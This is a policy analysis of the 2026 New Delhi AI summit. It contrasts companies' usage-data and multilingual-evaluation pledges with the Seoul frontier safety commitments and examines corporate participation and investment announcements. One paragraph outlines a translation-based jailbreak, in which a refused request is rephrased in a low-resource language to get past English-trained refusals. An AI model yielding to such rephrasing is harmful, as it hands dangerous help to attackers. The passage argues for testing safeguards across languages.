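| Publication | A safety framework, and public reports on implementation with some exceptions | Anonymised, aggregated usage insights |
| Deadline | Safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 | Usage insights by the next summit, in 2027; none reported for language testing |
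| Outside scrutiny | Companies explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part | None reported |
| Verification | No monitoring body | No monitoring body reported; companies are expected to report on themselves |
| Penalty for failure | None | None reported |

The bottom rows are nearly the same. Both texts depend on companies' goodwill and the possible embarrassment of breaking a promise, so the summit series did not move from firm commitments to soft ones. The texts differ mainly in what companies agreed to do.

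Keeping the Seoul commitments could be very expensive. A company that found its new model above its own threshold, with no adequate safeguard available, would have to give up a product it might have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on. The New Delhi commitments mostly require staff time and risk some embarrassment if the results are poor, so they are much easier to sign and more likely to be kept. They are also easier to assess in one respect, because anyone can see whether a usage report exists. Under the Seoul commitments, an outsider would struggle to establish whether a model's risk stayed below the threshold, since the developer both set the threshold and measured the risk.

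The New Delhi pledges have no counterpart to the four Seoul paragraphs on assessing risks, setting thresholds, applying mitigations and stopping development or deployment. They also lack the Seoul commitments to keep investing in the ability to do these things and to assign responsibility for them within the company. No account mentions any reference to the Seoul text in the pledges, even a courtesy mention like the one in the governments' Paris statement.

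The closest parallel is in transparency, since companies promised to publish something at both summits. The safety frameworks promised in Seoul set out a company's own limits, which critics can compare with its later conduct, while the usage reports promised in India contain facts about customers and no commitments by the company.

Usage reports could reveal something about dangerous uses of AI, but probably not much. Suppose that five conversations in a sample of ten million involve a serious attempt to make a biological weapon. Their share would round to zero in any published table, and aggregation is meant to hide individual cases anyway. A company looking for severe misuse has to search for those five conversations, which is a different task from measuring how common each use is.

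No reported part of the New Delhi commitments repeals or amends anything agreed in Seoul. The Seoul commitments to test models, set risk thresholds, and stop development or deployment if risks can't be kept below them have no end date. A company can keep all of them while publishing usage data, as promised in New Delhi. At least eleven of the Seoul companies did not sign in New Delhi, so the new text cannot have changed what they promised. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed both and now have two sets of commitments to keep.

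Judging by the documents alone, the companies did not carry the Seoul duties forward in their New Delhi pledges. There is also a reasonable worry that the new pledges could weaken the old ones informally. Officials and journalists have limited time, and in Geneva they may ask companies for the usage reports that are due and forget to ask about thresholds. Comparing the documents cannot show whether that will happen.

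### Misdescriptions of the pledges

Several published accounts overstate what the pledges contain or name the wrong signatories. Companies made the commitments and the Indian government announced them, but The Statesman's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that participating nations had agreed to them. This error might lead readers to assume that governments had taken on a duty to ensure the pledges were kept. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* correctly treats the commitments as separate from the declaration.

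Nolan's article in *Fortune* describes two promises, one about usage data and the other about languages, under the subheading "A pair of safety commitments". The descriptions are accurate and only the subheading is wrong, but readers who skim the article could conclude that companies had renewed their promises on severe risks.

The companies promised nothing about prices, computing power or the availability of their models. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* describes the pledges as intended to broaden access to frontier AI, and that may be a hope behind them, but a model that works well in Bengali is still of no use to people who can't afford it.

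An official Indian account also overstates both pledges. *‘Ask Our Experts’ Showcases Key Outcomes of India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) is a press release from the National e-Governance Division (NeGD), a government body that promotes digital services, about an online programme with two AI policy officials. It says companies promised to make practical uses of AI transparent and, separately, to build inclusive products that work in many languages. But aggregate usage statistics would not make any particular application transparent. A court that uses AI to transcribe hearings, for example, could not use them to find out why the system made a mistake. And in the minister's own announcement, companies promised to evaluate AI systems across languages, which is a smaller undertaking than building new ones.

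As reported, the pledges also do not encourage companies to invest in safety research. The closest equivalent is in the Seoul commitments, where companies promised to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce severe risks. The minister did not present better language benchmarks as safety research, though they might count under a generous definition.

### Is poor performance in a language a safety problem?

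DGA Group claims that the evaluation pledge ensures "safety testing extends to multilingual AI capabilities". Vaishnaw's wording does not directly support this, because he spoke of whether AI works effectively and did not mention safety tests. The claim could still be right in substance if a model's weakness in a language is itself dangerous.

A model's weakness in a local language can clearly be a safety problem in the everyday sense of the word. For example, someone who has been coughing for a month might describe the symptoms to a chatbot in Marathi. If the model misses a local expression for coughing blood and suggests rest and hot drinks, the patient could lose weeks before starting treatment for tuberculosis. With millions of users, errors like this could do a great deal of harm, mostly to people with the least access to a doctor. Bhatia and colleagues write of testing a system's "utility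 or safety" in the setting where people will use it, and for medical advice the two are hard to separate.

The Seoul commitments were narrower, covering only severe risks. If the word "safety" applies equally to every harmful malfunction, a company could improve its model's medical answers in Marathi and present this as progress on safety, without having tested whether the model can help someone make a weapon. Both kinds of work are worth doing.

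The two problems overlap in the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but if most of the training examples are in English, the refusals may not hold in other languages. The model's technical knowledge can carry over more easily than its refusals. An attacker who is refused in English could then translate the question into a language with little training data, get an answer and translate it back. A developer that has tested its safeguards only in English therefore does not know how much risk remains, which under the Seoul commitments it should know before releasing the model.

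Multilingual testing of this kind would help a company keep its Seoul promises. The evaluation pledge allows it but, as reported, does not require it, and the tests that the minister described would not detect the problem. Testing whether a model answers questions about tuberculosis correctly in Swahili does not show whether it refuses questions about spreading a disease. A developer that improves its model's Swahili without checking the safeguards could satisfy the New Delhi pledge and still make the model riskier, because a more fluent model is more useful to fraudsters as well as doctors.

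## Which companies took part and what roles they had

The thirteen signatories were a small share of the companies at the summit in New Delhi. Singh and colleagues put attendance at approximately 600,000, with delegations from more than 100 countries, 22 heads of state or government and over 300 exhibitors. But DW (2026) reported an expected attendance of about 250,000, and Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* estimated the crowd at the main venue at 50,000. The highest figure may count people once for each day they attended.

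Nearly all attendees came for a trade exhibition and several hundred talks, which shared a venue with the leaders' meetings but were otherwise largely separate. The leaders met on 19 February, when the organisers closed the site to the public. The official announcement for that day, PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February* (2026), lists more than 500 "Global AI Leaders" and around 60 ministers and vice ministers among the summit's participants. About 100 of the 500 were chief executives and founders, according to NDTV's *PM Modi, Macron, Sundar Pichai, Top Tech Bosses* (2026). A company described as taking part can therefore be a startup that rented a stall or Google, whose chief executive met with Prime Minister Modi.

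### The channels open to companies

The table lists six settings where companies might have taken part. "Official text" here means the governments' declaration or one of the voluntary documents attached to it.

| Channel | Who could take part | Could it alter an official text? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening ceremony, 19 February | Heads of state and government, the UN secretary-general and invited executives | No, though the minister announced the companies' own pledges there |
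| Leaders' Plenary, 19 February | Governments and international organisations | Hardly, because officials had already settled the declaration |
| CEO Roundtable, 19 February | Modi, the IT minister and about 28 invited executives | No sign that it did |
| Working groups, before the summit | Governments, international organisations and experts | Yes |
| Exhibition, 16 to 21 February | Companies, startups, universities and governments, with the public as visitors | No |
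| Talks and side events | Organisers of accredited sessions; guests at private events | Not directly |

At the opening ceremony, executives spoke from the same stage as Modi, the French president and the UN secretary-general, according to Zee Business' *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). For a group photograph that day, Modi held hands with a row of mostly American technology executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of its rival Anthropic raised their fists instead of joining hands, according to NDTV's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 live updates* (2026).

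Executives did not have a similar role in the Leaders' Plenary. Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026) lists only governments and the International Monetary Fund as speakers in the first part, and ministers, the president of the European Commission and officials from bodies such as the International Labour Organization in the second.

Digital Watch lists the CEO Roundtable under the same title, as the plenary's afternoon session, but Vaishnaw opens the meeting by calling it a round table with about 28 chief executives, which suggests that the companies did not join the heads of state in their plenary. The speaker list has 29 people from business, alongside Modi, Vaishnaw and former British prime minister Rishi Sunak. Eight of the 29 came from companies that had signed the Seoul commitments: two from Google and one each from Anthropic, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The others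 included chipmakers, venture capitalists, a parcel carrier and a medical equipment manufacturer.

IANS's *PM Modi to inaugurate AI Impact Summit today* (2026) had said that the meeting would focus on investment, research partnerships, supply chains and large-scale deployment, and it mostly did. Vaishnaw called on the executives one at a time and asked them to be brief, which left little room for discussion. Some reported on tasks Modi had set them earlier. Shantanu Narayen of Adobe said the prime minister had asked for more work on creativity and on tracing the origin of digital content, and he offered free software for students and a content authenticity initiative. When Jeetu Patel of Cisco finished without mentioning Make in India, the government's campaign for domestic manufacturing, Vaishnaw told him he had to commit to it in front of the prime minister, and Patel did.

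Companies also made requests. Brad Smith of Microsoft hoped that countries could protect their digital sovereignty while letting technology services cross borders. Roy Jakobs of Philips wanted researchers to have easier access to India's health data. The official account, PMIndia's *PM highlights global commitment to responsible AI at CEO Roundtable* (2026), consists mostly of a social media post in which Modi calls the discussions "insightful and forward-looking". The account mentions no agreed text and no response to these requests.

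The working groups offered a better chance to shape official documents because they prepared the charters and principles that the declaration mentions. Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Chennai* (2026) describes the participants as governments, international organisations and experts. This is consistent with Balaraman Ravindran's statement that no companies took part in the safety group, which he chaired. However, "experts" could have included company employees in the other six groups.

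The exhibition was open to far more companies. PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Expo 2026 on 16th February* (2026) announced over 600 startups and 13 country pavilions. Companies also ran many of the talks. Shortly before the summit, Apar Gupta, a lawyer and founder of the digital rights group the Internet Freedom Foundation, analysed the programme's 793 public events. Gupta's *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026) found that government bodies helped organise about 40 per cent of them, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35 per cent. On those figures, business had about 280 events, and everyone outside government and business had about 200.

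Other meetings took place in hotels. Delegates told Devex that some of the best conversations were at private dinners near the venue, partly because queues and traffic had made the official programme hard to use. On 20 February, Vaishnaw opened a breakfast on AI sovereignty that Bloomberg New Economy (2026) held for senior leaders at the Leela Palace. An executive with a serious request for a minister would probably prefer a private dinner to the roundtable, because a dinner leaves much less of a public record.

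### American developers, chipmakers and cloud firms

American companies supplied more than half of the business speakers at the roundtable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent their chief executives, Altman, Amodei and Sundar Pichai, and Google DeepMind sent Demis Hassabis. Microsoft sent Smith, its president and vice chair, and Meta sent Alexandr Wang, who leads the development of its AI models. Amazon, which signed the New Delhi commitments, and xAI, which had signed in Seoul, are not on the roundtable's speaker list.

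Most of the developers presented themselves as partners in spreading AI. Pichai promised work on agriculture, health care and language access, where he said Modi had challenged Google to help. Wang talked about AI tools for the tens of millions of small Indian businesses on WhatsApp and Facebook. Amodei told the roundtable that Anthropic already published statistics on how people use its models, and he encouraged other companies to do the same. One of the two pledges Vaishnaw had announced earlier that day was on usage insights, so it partly described what Anthropic, at least, was already doing.

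The best-known absentee was Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia. The company confirmed on 14 February, two days before the summit began, that he would not travel, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Huang won't attend India AI summit next week* (2026). Nvidia's managing director for South Asia later said Huang was ill, as Fortune's *Inside India’s AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported. Jay Puri, a senior executive, led the company's delegation instead.

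Bill Gates pulled out hours before his scheduled keynote speech on 19 February. A Reuters report in Daily Maverick (2026) called this another blow to an event already suffering from poor organisation and traffic chaos. Gates no longer runs Microsoft, so his withdrawal does not show how interested the company was in the summit, and Smith spoke at the roundtable the same day.

Two other American chip companies did send their chief executives. Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm said his company's Indian team had just designed the country's first two-nanometre chip, and Sanjay Mehrotra of Micron described a new plant for assembling and testing memory chips. Neither company is known for developing frontier models, and the two pledges have little to do with their business. They attended because India wants a larger share of the hardware industry that AI depends on.

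Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, which provides internet infrastructure and security to many AI firms, was more critical of the market than most of the Americans at the roundtable. He proposed judging progress by whether there are "500,000 AI companies, not five", and by whether journalists and small businesses can earn money from AI systems that use their work. Cloudflare would gain customers in such a market, but nobody else from an American company proposed a comparable test of the industry's conduct.

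### Indian model developers and conglomerates

Indian developers used the summit to launch models. Sarvam AI presented two language models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). Both use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model is active for each piece of text, so they need less computation per answer than conventional models of the same size. Sarvam also launched models for speech and images, and smart glasses that Modi tried on at the exhibition.

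BharatGen, a government-backed developer, launched Param2, a 17-billion-parameter model that supports 22 Indian languages and accepts more than one kind of input, such as text and images. Smaller models are cheaper to run, which may matter more to an Indian state government than a high score on an English-language benchmark. But a launch does not show that a model works well in all 22 languages. Both companies signed the pledge to strengthen contextual evaluation, and publishing such evaluations of their own models would be a good start.

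The state supports developers like these with cheap computing and shared data. According to Digital Watch, Modi told the Leaders' Plenary that India's national AI programme had 38,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run models), would add 24,000 within six months, and would offer startups computing power at a very affordable rate. The programme had also shared more than 7,500 datasets and 270 models as a national resource. Singh and colleagues report a target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. The additions Modi announced would bring the total to 62,000, which is 38,000 short of that target.

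How independent this would make India is debatable. Vaishnaw told the roundtable that a chip fabrication plant would come "very soon", so Indian developers still relied on imported chips in February. In the collection by Singh and colleagues, Konark Bhandari argues that India should not attempt a "sovereignty moonshot" in computing. He recommends finding bottlenecks in the international supply chain, such as processor packaging and testing, and building enough capacity there to strengthen India's bargaining position. On this view, the plant Mehrotra described could do as much for India's autonomy as another language model, if India keeps some control over what happens there.

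The Indian business leaders on the roundtable's speaker list were Mukesh Ambani of Reliance, Natarajan Chandrasekaran of Tata, Sunil Bharti Mittal of the telephone company Airtel and Nandan Nilekani of the IT services company Infosys. The list includes none of the four Indian developers known to have signed the New Delhi commitments. Modi met the heads of 16 startups in AI and other advanced technologies at a separate roundtable, according to PMIndia's *PM holds roundtable with CEOs of AI and deeptech startups*.

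The conglomerates have advantages over new model developers, mainly their networks, capital and customers. Ambani said that Reliance and its telecommunications arm, Jio, had built digital infrastructure for over a billion people. He promised to make AI affordable for every Indian, to give priority to education, health care and agriculture, and to invest a very large sum. Chandrasekaran said Tata would build AI infrastructure at every layer from chips to data centres. If these plans succeed, Indian developers may come to depend on a few domestic groups for computing power and access to users, much as developers elsewhere depend on American cloud providers.

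Nilekani cited an app that uses AI to advise on cattle health as an example of what an established network can do. He said that Modi made a suggestion on 8 January, and that by 11 February the app was available to the 3.6 million farmers who supply Amul, a dairy cooperative. The cooperative's existing ties with its farmers presumably helped it distribute the app this quickly. The example does not show how many farmers used the app or whether their cattle were healthier.

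### Mistral and companies from elsewhere

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told the roundtable that he expected AI to account for a sizeable share of the world's output within years. If a few suppliers control it, he said, they can charge excessive prices and take most of the wealth it creates, leaving other countries with an "extractive economy". He proposed open-source technology, which customers can modify and run "without external control". An Indian bank that runs such a model on its own machines would not lose access if the developer raised its prices or a foreign government ordered it to stop serving India.

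Mensch has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, since Mistral is smaller than its American rivals and openness is one of its selling points. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* makes a similar criticism of closed systems, in which a single provider controls the model, the platform, the price and the safeguards. The argument is good but incomplete, because an open model removes only one kind of dependence. The bank would still need imported chips, and unless it could train a replacement, it would rely on Mistral or another foreign developer for the next version.

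Open models also complicate the frontier-risk commitments, because a developer cannot withdraw released weights if it later discovers a dangerous capability. A Seoul signatory such as Mistral would therefore have to do its promised testing before release. Mensch discussed economic power and languages at the roundtable, but not this problem.

Other participants described sovereignty in ways that suited their own position. Sébastien Fabre of Safran, a French aerospace company, said it meant being able to run modular systems on national infrastructure, and that it "is not isolation". At the plenary, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said countries needed a choice other than "between a hegemon and a hyperscaler" (a company that runs enormous data centres). Nearly everyone at the summit could support sovereignty defined this flexibly, including companies that want to sell it as a service.

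The Emirati company G42 took part in the roundtable. Its representative, Mansour Ibrahim Al Mansouri, described two kinds of "intelligence factory" that it was building with Indian partners, one for large-scale AI computing and one for software agents that businesses could use. The president of Saudi Arabia's state data and AI authority spoke in the plenary about a national training scheme and an Arabic language model. Companies and governments are less clearly separated in the Gulf than in the United States, and a Saudi official could promote a model in the plenary, where an American executive could not.

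Takahito Tokita, the chief executive of Fujitsu, was the only Japanese executive on the roundtable's list. He spoke about computing power, data sovereignty and research on ethics, and said Japan had a lot to learn from India.

South Korea's deputy prime minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, spoke in the plenary of moving from the commitment made in Seoul towards "tangible action and measurable impact", but did not specify what companies had promised there. No Korean company is on the roundtable's list, though Naver and Samsung Electronics had both signed the Seoul commitments at the summit their government co-hosted.

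**China.** No Chinese company spoke at the roundtable either. Chen Jiaqiang, a vice minister of science and technology, is listed for the plenary but did not speak. A participant cited in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) said there was almost no Chinese participation, and DGA Group's account agrees. The most widely discussed Chinese product at the exhibition was a robot dog shown by Galgotias University, a private Indian institution, rather than by its Chinese maker, Unitree. A university representative presented it as the university's own work, but social media users recognised it as a model Unitree sells. Officials told the university to leave its stall.

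Absence from the roundtable list is weak evidence that a company stayed away from the summit. Neither Nvidia nor Sarvam is on the list, but Nvidia had a delegation in the city and Sarvam launched its most important models that week. A Korean or Chinese firm could also have had a stall in the exhibition or held meetings at a hotel.

### Access, parity and influence

Gupta's main criticism, published the day before the summit opened, was that the summit's structure "grants multinational corporations parity with sovereign governments". He pointed to the CEO Roundtable and the Leaders' Plenary and noted that labour leaders, human rights defenders and marginalised communities had no forum of similar rank. In his view, this makes it seem normal for AI companies to negotiate their own industry's rules directly with states.

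Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, report that civil society was not allowed to attend on 19 February, when the heads of state and senior executives were there. The summit was fairly open to civil society groups on other days. Organisers accredited their sessions, and Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, who work for two organisations concerned with digital rights and communication governance, helped to hold an event for more than 400 people. But they found that these discussions had little connection with governments' decisions. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) also criticises the lack of strong representation for civil society and workers' organisations.

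The claim that companies had parity with governments goes too far. It would be more accurate to say that they ranked below governments and well above everyone else. No company spoke in the plenary sessions that Digital Watch recorded, and the declaration that India's Ministry of External Affairs published is in the name of "participants from countries and international organizations". The head of the International Labour Organization and an official from the UN human rights office gave workers and human rights some representation in the plenary, but neither is a substitute for a trade union or a campaign group, which can criticise a host government more freely than a UN agency can.

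The summit's official website, IndiaAI, gave a different account, describing the roundtable as a place for industry leaders, investors and policymakers to discuss strategic priorities, investment and responsible AI. The Indian government wanted companies to build data centres and train workers, so it had good reason to meet the people who could authorise the spending. It also opened most of the summit to the public, which earlier hosts had not done on a comparable scale. But public access on the other days did not let a union question Altman in front of Modi. As Brookings argues, company leaders' claims tend to go unchallenged when civil society is absent.

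It is harder to establish whether this access gave companies influence over the official texts. Officials had settled the declaration before the roundtable, so a company that wanted to change it would have had to approach them earlier, which it could have done without sending anyone to New Delhi. The earlier drafts and the comments officials received on them would be much better evidence of influence than a guest list.

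Mehrotra's remarks at the roundtable do hint at corporate influence, though on tax policy. Micron had evidently made its requests well before the summit. He thanked Modi for budget measures on advance pricing agreements, which settle beforehand how a multinational's internal transactions will be taxed. He said the latest budget set a two-year timeline for concluding them, which gave Micron and the rest of the chip industry more certainty, and he praised the government for "always listening in terms of what is needed".

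## What the investment announcements amounted to

Tax policy also helps explain the week's largest investment announcements. Adarsh Ranjan, writing in the collection by Singh and colleagues, notes that India's 2026–27 budget introduced a long-term tax holiday for cloud providers that use data centres in the country. He adds that building a data centre there costs about $7 per watt of capacity, among the lowest in the world, and that India generates nearly 20 per cent of global data but has only around 3 per cent of global data centre capacity. These conditions gave companies good reasons to build in India regardless of the summit.

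The companies also wanted customers. Anthropic announced that India had become its second-largest market, according to Nolan. Smith and Crampton (2026), in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*, a post on Microsoft's blog, write that India has 24 million developers on GitHub, the company's code-sharing site, and that only one country has more.

### The main announcements

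Two of the largest figures in the table below come from the companies' own publications: Smith and Crampton's post and Adani Group's *Adani Commits USD 100 Bn to Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026). Reliance's figure comes from Mukesh Ambani's speech, which FinTech BizNews' *AI Is Akshaya Patra, RIL To Invest Rs10 Tn* (2026) reproduces in full. He gave the amount in rupees, and the dollar value is from an AFP report in The Daily Star, *Reliance announces $110b investment at AI summit*. The other rows rely on press accounts, mainly Nolan's and *Business-to-Business Deals at India AI Impact Summit 2026* from India's World. Data centre sizes are in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW) of electrical power.

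| Company | Amount or size | Period | Place | New at the summit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance and its telecoms arm, Jio | $110 billion (10 trillion rupees) | Seven years from 2026 | Jamnagar, plus a nationwide network | New total; building at Jamnagar had already begun |
| Adani | $100 billion | By 2035 | Several sites, including Visakhapatnam and Noida | New total; builds on earlier partnerships with Google and Microsoft |
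| Microsoft | $50 billion | By 2030 | Global South | New total; much of it continues existing spending |
| Google | $15 billion AI hub | None reported | Visakhapatnam | Announced earlier |
| Google | Two $30 million funds, for AI in government and in science | None reported | None reported | New |
| OpenAI and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) | 100 MW, with room to grow to 1 GW | None reported | India | New |
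| Anthropic | An office; no amount reported | Opening announced in February 2026 | Bengaluru | Opening new |
| Larsen & Toubro and Nvidia | 30 MW and 40 MW | None reported | Chennai and Mumbai | New |
| AMD and TCS | Up to 200 MW | None reported | India | Expands an existing partnership |

The "new" column matters because official totals mixed old plans with new ones. For example, the IT ministry's closing tally, carried by Asianet Newsable, lists the Visakhapatnam hub among Sundar Pichai's announcements. Adani Group had already described its part in the project as an existing partnership on 17 February.

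Microsoft's $50 billion also commits the company to little it was not already doing. Smith and Crampton wrote that Microsoft was "on pace" to invest this sum. In its last fiscal year it put more than $8 billion into data centres serving the Global South and more than $2 billion into technology and training programmes there. Five years at that rate comes to $50 billion. The $2 billion includes discounts on Microsoft's own products, which many people would not call investment. As for India's share, Deccan Herald reports that in December 2025 Microsoft had promised $17.5 billion for 2026 to 2029, on top of $3 billion announced in January 2025.

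The sums set aside for public benefit were much smaller. Google's two new funds total $60 million, or 0.4 per cent of the cost of its hub.

### How much of the $200 billion could arrive in two years?

Ashwini Vaishnaw said he expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and "deep tech" within two years, Nolan reported. Reliance and Adani pledged a combined $210 billion, but they plan to spend it over a much longer period, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

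If each company spread its investment evenly, Reliance's $110 billion over seven years would come to $15.7 billion a year, or about $31 billion in two years. Adani's $100 billion would be spread over nine or ten years, depending on whether 2035 is included, which comes to $20 billion to $22 billion in two years. Together they would invest a little over $50 billion by early 2028, about a quarter of what the minister expected.

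Other announcements close only part of the gap. An even share of Microsoft's money for India adds about $9 billion. Yotta, an Indian data centre company, plans a $2 billion computing hub, and the private equity firm Blackstone led a $600 million investment in Neysa, an Indian cloud startup. Even if one generously assumes that Google completes its entire $15 billion hub within two years and that the venture capital firms General Catalyst and Lightspeed invest all of the $5 billion and $10 billion they promised, the total comes to only about $95 billion. Some of that may be counted twice, since Adani is a partner in Google's hub. The deals between OpenAI and TCS and between Larsen & Toubro and Nvidia have no published value, but they would have to be enormous to make up the rest.

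The assumption of even spending could be wrong. If Reliance and Adani each spent half of their pledges in the first two years, they would contribute $105 billion, and the other items would bring the total to nearly $150 billion. To reach $200 billion by themselves, the two companies would have to spend 95 per cent of their pledges in those two years.

Reliance's own schedule suggests a slow start instead. Ambani promised a little over 120 MW of capacity in 2026. At Ranjan's $7 per watt, which presumably excludes the chips, that would cost about $840 million. Business Standard's *AMI orders 9,000 NVIDIA Rubin GPUs, plans $8 bn capex* reports that another Indian company expects to spend over $8 billion on its first 200 MW. At that rate, Reliance's 2026 capacity could cost about $5 billion with chips, which is still less than a third of the average yearly spending it pledged. This is only a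 rough check, because the pledge also covers Jio's network and sites that will open later.

Ten trillion rupees over seven years averages 1.43 trillion a year, and even that average would strain Reliance Industries. Its *Chairman and Managing Director's Statement*, dated 27 May 2026, reports earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation of 2.08 trillion rupees for the last financial year. AI would take more than two-thirds of that, and the group also has refineries, shops and a telephone network to maintain. Borrowing and outside partners could make the spending affordable. Ambani's statement describes the group's AI business but does not repeat the 10 trillion rupee figure.

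Vaishnaw may have meant pledges he expected companies to make within two years, not money they would spend. The ministry's closing tally gives no time limit. India's World cites an official figure of more than $250 billion for infrastructure alone, which is higher than the estimate for all AI-linked investment, so officials were evidently not counting the same things each time. If $200 billion arrived in two years, India would receive $100 billion a year, a quarter of the $400 billion that went into American AI data centres in 2025, according to another essay in the Carnegie India collection.

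### Intentions, contracts and money spent

A company can drop an announced plan with little consequence beyond some embarrassment. A signed contract gives another party a right to delivery or payment, though many contracts contain exit clauses. Money already spent on land, buildings or chips is much better evidence that a project will go ahead, although some companies abandon half-finished sites.

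Most of the headline amounts announced in New Delhi were intentions. Adani Enterprises filed *Adani Commits USD 100 Bn to Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) with India's stock exchanges, along with a short covering letter that calls it a media release and mentions no contract or approved budget. In the release, Adani says it will expand its "existing 2 GW" data centre platform towards 5 GW. But Ranjan puts the whole country's installed capacity at about 1.5 GW in 2025, so the 2 GW must include sites that Adani had not yet finished. The partners in Larsen & Toubro's venture described it as a gigawatt-scale "AI factory", but the two sites with a stated size total 70 MW, or 7 per cent of a gigawatt.

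OpenAI's arrangement with TCS was firmer. India's World calls it a definitive agreement, under which OpenAI becomes the first customer of TCS's new data centre business. The agreement starts at 100 MW and could later grow to the gigawatt mentioned in some coverage. Infosys also agreed to build Anthropic's Claude models into its software for banks and other regulated industries. That deal could bring in revenue quickly because it doesn't require a new data centre.

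Two projects outside the table show how long the steps can take and how much the amounts depend on what a company includes. *Colt DCS, RMZ begin construction of third data centre* (Ayush, 2026) describes a joint venture that announced plans in 2024 to invest $1.7 billion in Indian data centres. The partners began preparing the ground for a 64 MW building near Mumbai in December 2025. By October 2026 they had signed a large cloud customer and were constructing the building. On the same timetable, a project pledged in February 2026 would be under construction in 2028.

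In the other project, AM Group signed a memorandum of understanding with the state of Uttar Pradesh for a 1 GW computing hub costing about $25 billion. According to Financial Express' *Uttar Pradesh’s Jewar to get 384 MW data centre hub* (2026), the first phase is 384 MW, is due in 2028 and will cost 269 billion rupees, or roughly $3 billion. That is 38 per cent of the planned capacity for 12 per cent of the cost. The smaller sum probably covers the building, while the larger one includes the chips, since $3 billion is just under $8 per watt, close to Ranjan's figure for construction. The same dollar pledge can therefore mean very different amounts of computing, depending on whether it includes chips.

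### Progress by late 2026

Reliance has the clearest near-term target. Yadav (2026) reported in *Reliance AGM 2026* that, at its annual meeting in June, the company repeated its February promise of 120 MW by the end of the year. It is not clear whether any of that capacity was running by October.

On 10 June, Reliance and Meta announced that Reliance would build a 168 MW data centre at Jamnagar within two years and lease capacity there to Meta, according to The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026). A lease to a company of Meta's size makes it easier to borrow money for construction, so the agreement is a real step beyond the February speech.

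Adani Enterprises (2026) made a more tentative announcement in a filing on 15 June, saying that it and the American manufacturer Jabil "target" a strategic alliance to build AI data centre infrastructure. The word "target" suggests that they had not yet concluded one. None of these developments is a cancellation or a finished data centre.

### Would the investment widen access?

Ambani made the most direct case that it would. He told the summit that the biggest constraint on AI was scarce and expensive computing, and promised to cut the cost of "intelligence" as dramatically as Jio had cut the cost of mobile data. The comparison has some force because Jio has over 500 million subscribers and Indian data prices are among the lowest in the world. Part of the plan is "edge" computing, which places small computing sites close to users so answers arrive quickly. A clinic or village shop could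 then use an AI service over an ordinary phone connection.

Mobile data may be a poor guide to AI prices, though. Once a network exists, carrying one more video costs very little, but every answer from an AI model uses expensive chips and electricity. Ambani gave no target price or date. Adani Group promised to reserve "a significant portion" of its graphics chips for Indian startups and researchers, but gave no percentage. The government, by contrast, has said how many chips it plans to add under its own programme.

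Smith and Crampton argue that poorer countries cannot pay for all the data centres, power lines and internet connections they need without foreign investors. They report that Microsoft and its partners had extended internet access to 117 million people in Africa. They also cite Microsoft's own estimate that the rate of AI use in the Global North is about twice that in the South. Someone clearly has to pay for the infrastructure, and few governments could match these sums.

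Data centres in India may serve users abroad. The one at Jamnagar will support Meta's "global infrastructure", according to the joint statement. AM Group wants foreign cloud companies and AI laboratories as customers, and Yotta also plans to sell to buyers abroad. India would still gain construction work, rent and engineering experience, and some foreign firms will use local capacity to serve local customers, as OpenAI intends to do with TCS. Whether an Indian startup gets cheaper computing depends on how much capacity is left after the large tenants have signed and what the owner charges.

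### Dependence on foreign suppliers

The projects announced that week rely heavily on foreign technology, although Ambani said that "India cannot afford to rent intelligence." Larsen & Toubro and Yotta plan to use Nvidia's processors, and TCS is working with AMD. G42 announced its supercomputer for India with Cerebras, another American chip designer. Arthur Mensch's warning about relying on a few suppliers therefore applies to hardware too. American officials at the summit offered their country's technology as the basis for other countries' sovereign AI.

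Companies answered this concern mostly with promises about control of data. Smith and Crampton say that Microsoft offers "sovereign controls" in its cloud and that customers keep their own intellectual property. TCS's data centres would let OpenAI's models run inside India and meet India's rules on where data must stay. Such arrangements can protect an Indian hospital's records from misuse abroad, but they would not help if the supplier withdrew the model or the US government restricted exports of the next generation of chips.

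Konark Bhandari's essay for Carnegie India raises a different risk, that the worldwide boom in AI spending may not last. If it ended suddenly, decisions made in California could leave India with unfinished sites and unpaid loans. He thinks India should still build, but more selectively. The largest pledges, though, were for data centres, which need more capital than any other part of the infrastructure.

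### Water and electricity

Ranjan's essay gives the most detailed account of the resources the expansion could use, but his water figures are inconsistent. At his rate of 25.5 million litres per megawatt a year, the 1.5 GW that India had in 2025 would use about 38 billion litres, yet he puts total consumption that year at 150 billion. The larger figure may include water used at power stations. He expects the total to reach 358 billion litres by 2030, when capacity may be 9 GW, but his per-megawatt rate would give about 230 billion.

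For a country of 1.4 billion people, even 358 billion litres is less than one litre per person per day, so the main worry is local supply rather than the national total. Most of India's data centres are in Mumbai, Hyderabad, Delhi, Bengaluru and Chennai, which Ranjan describes as the country's most water-stressed cities. A site that draws on groundwater or the municipal supply competes with nearby households and farms. Data centres also need the most cooling in the hottest months, when water is often scarce.

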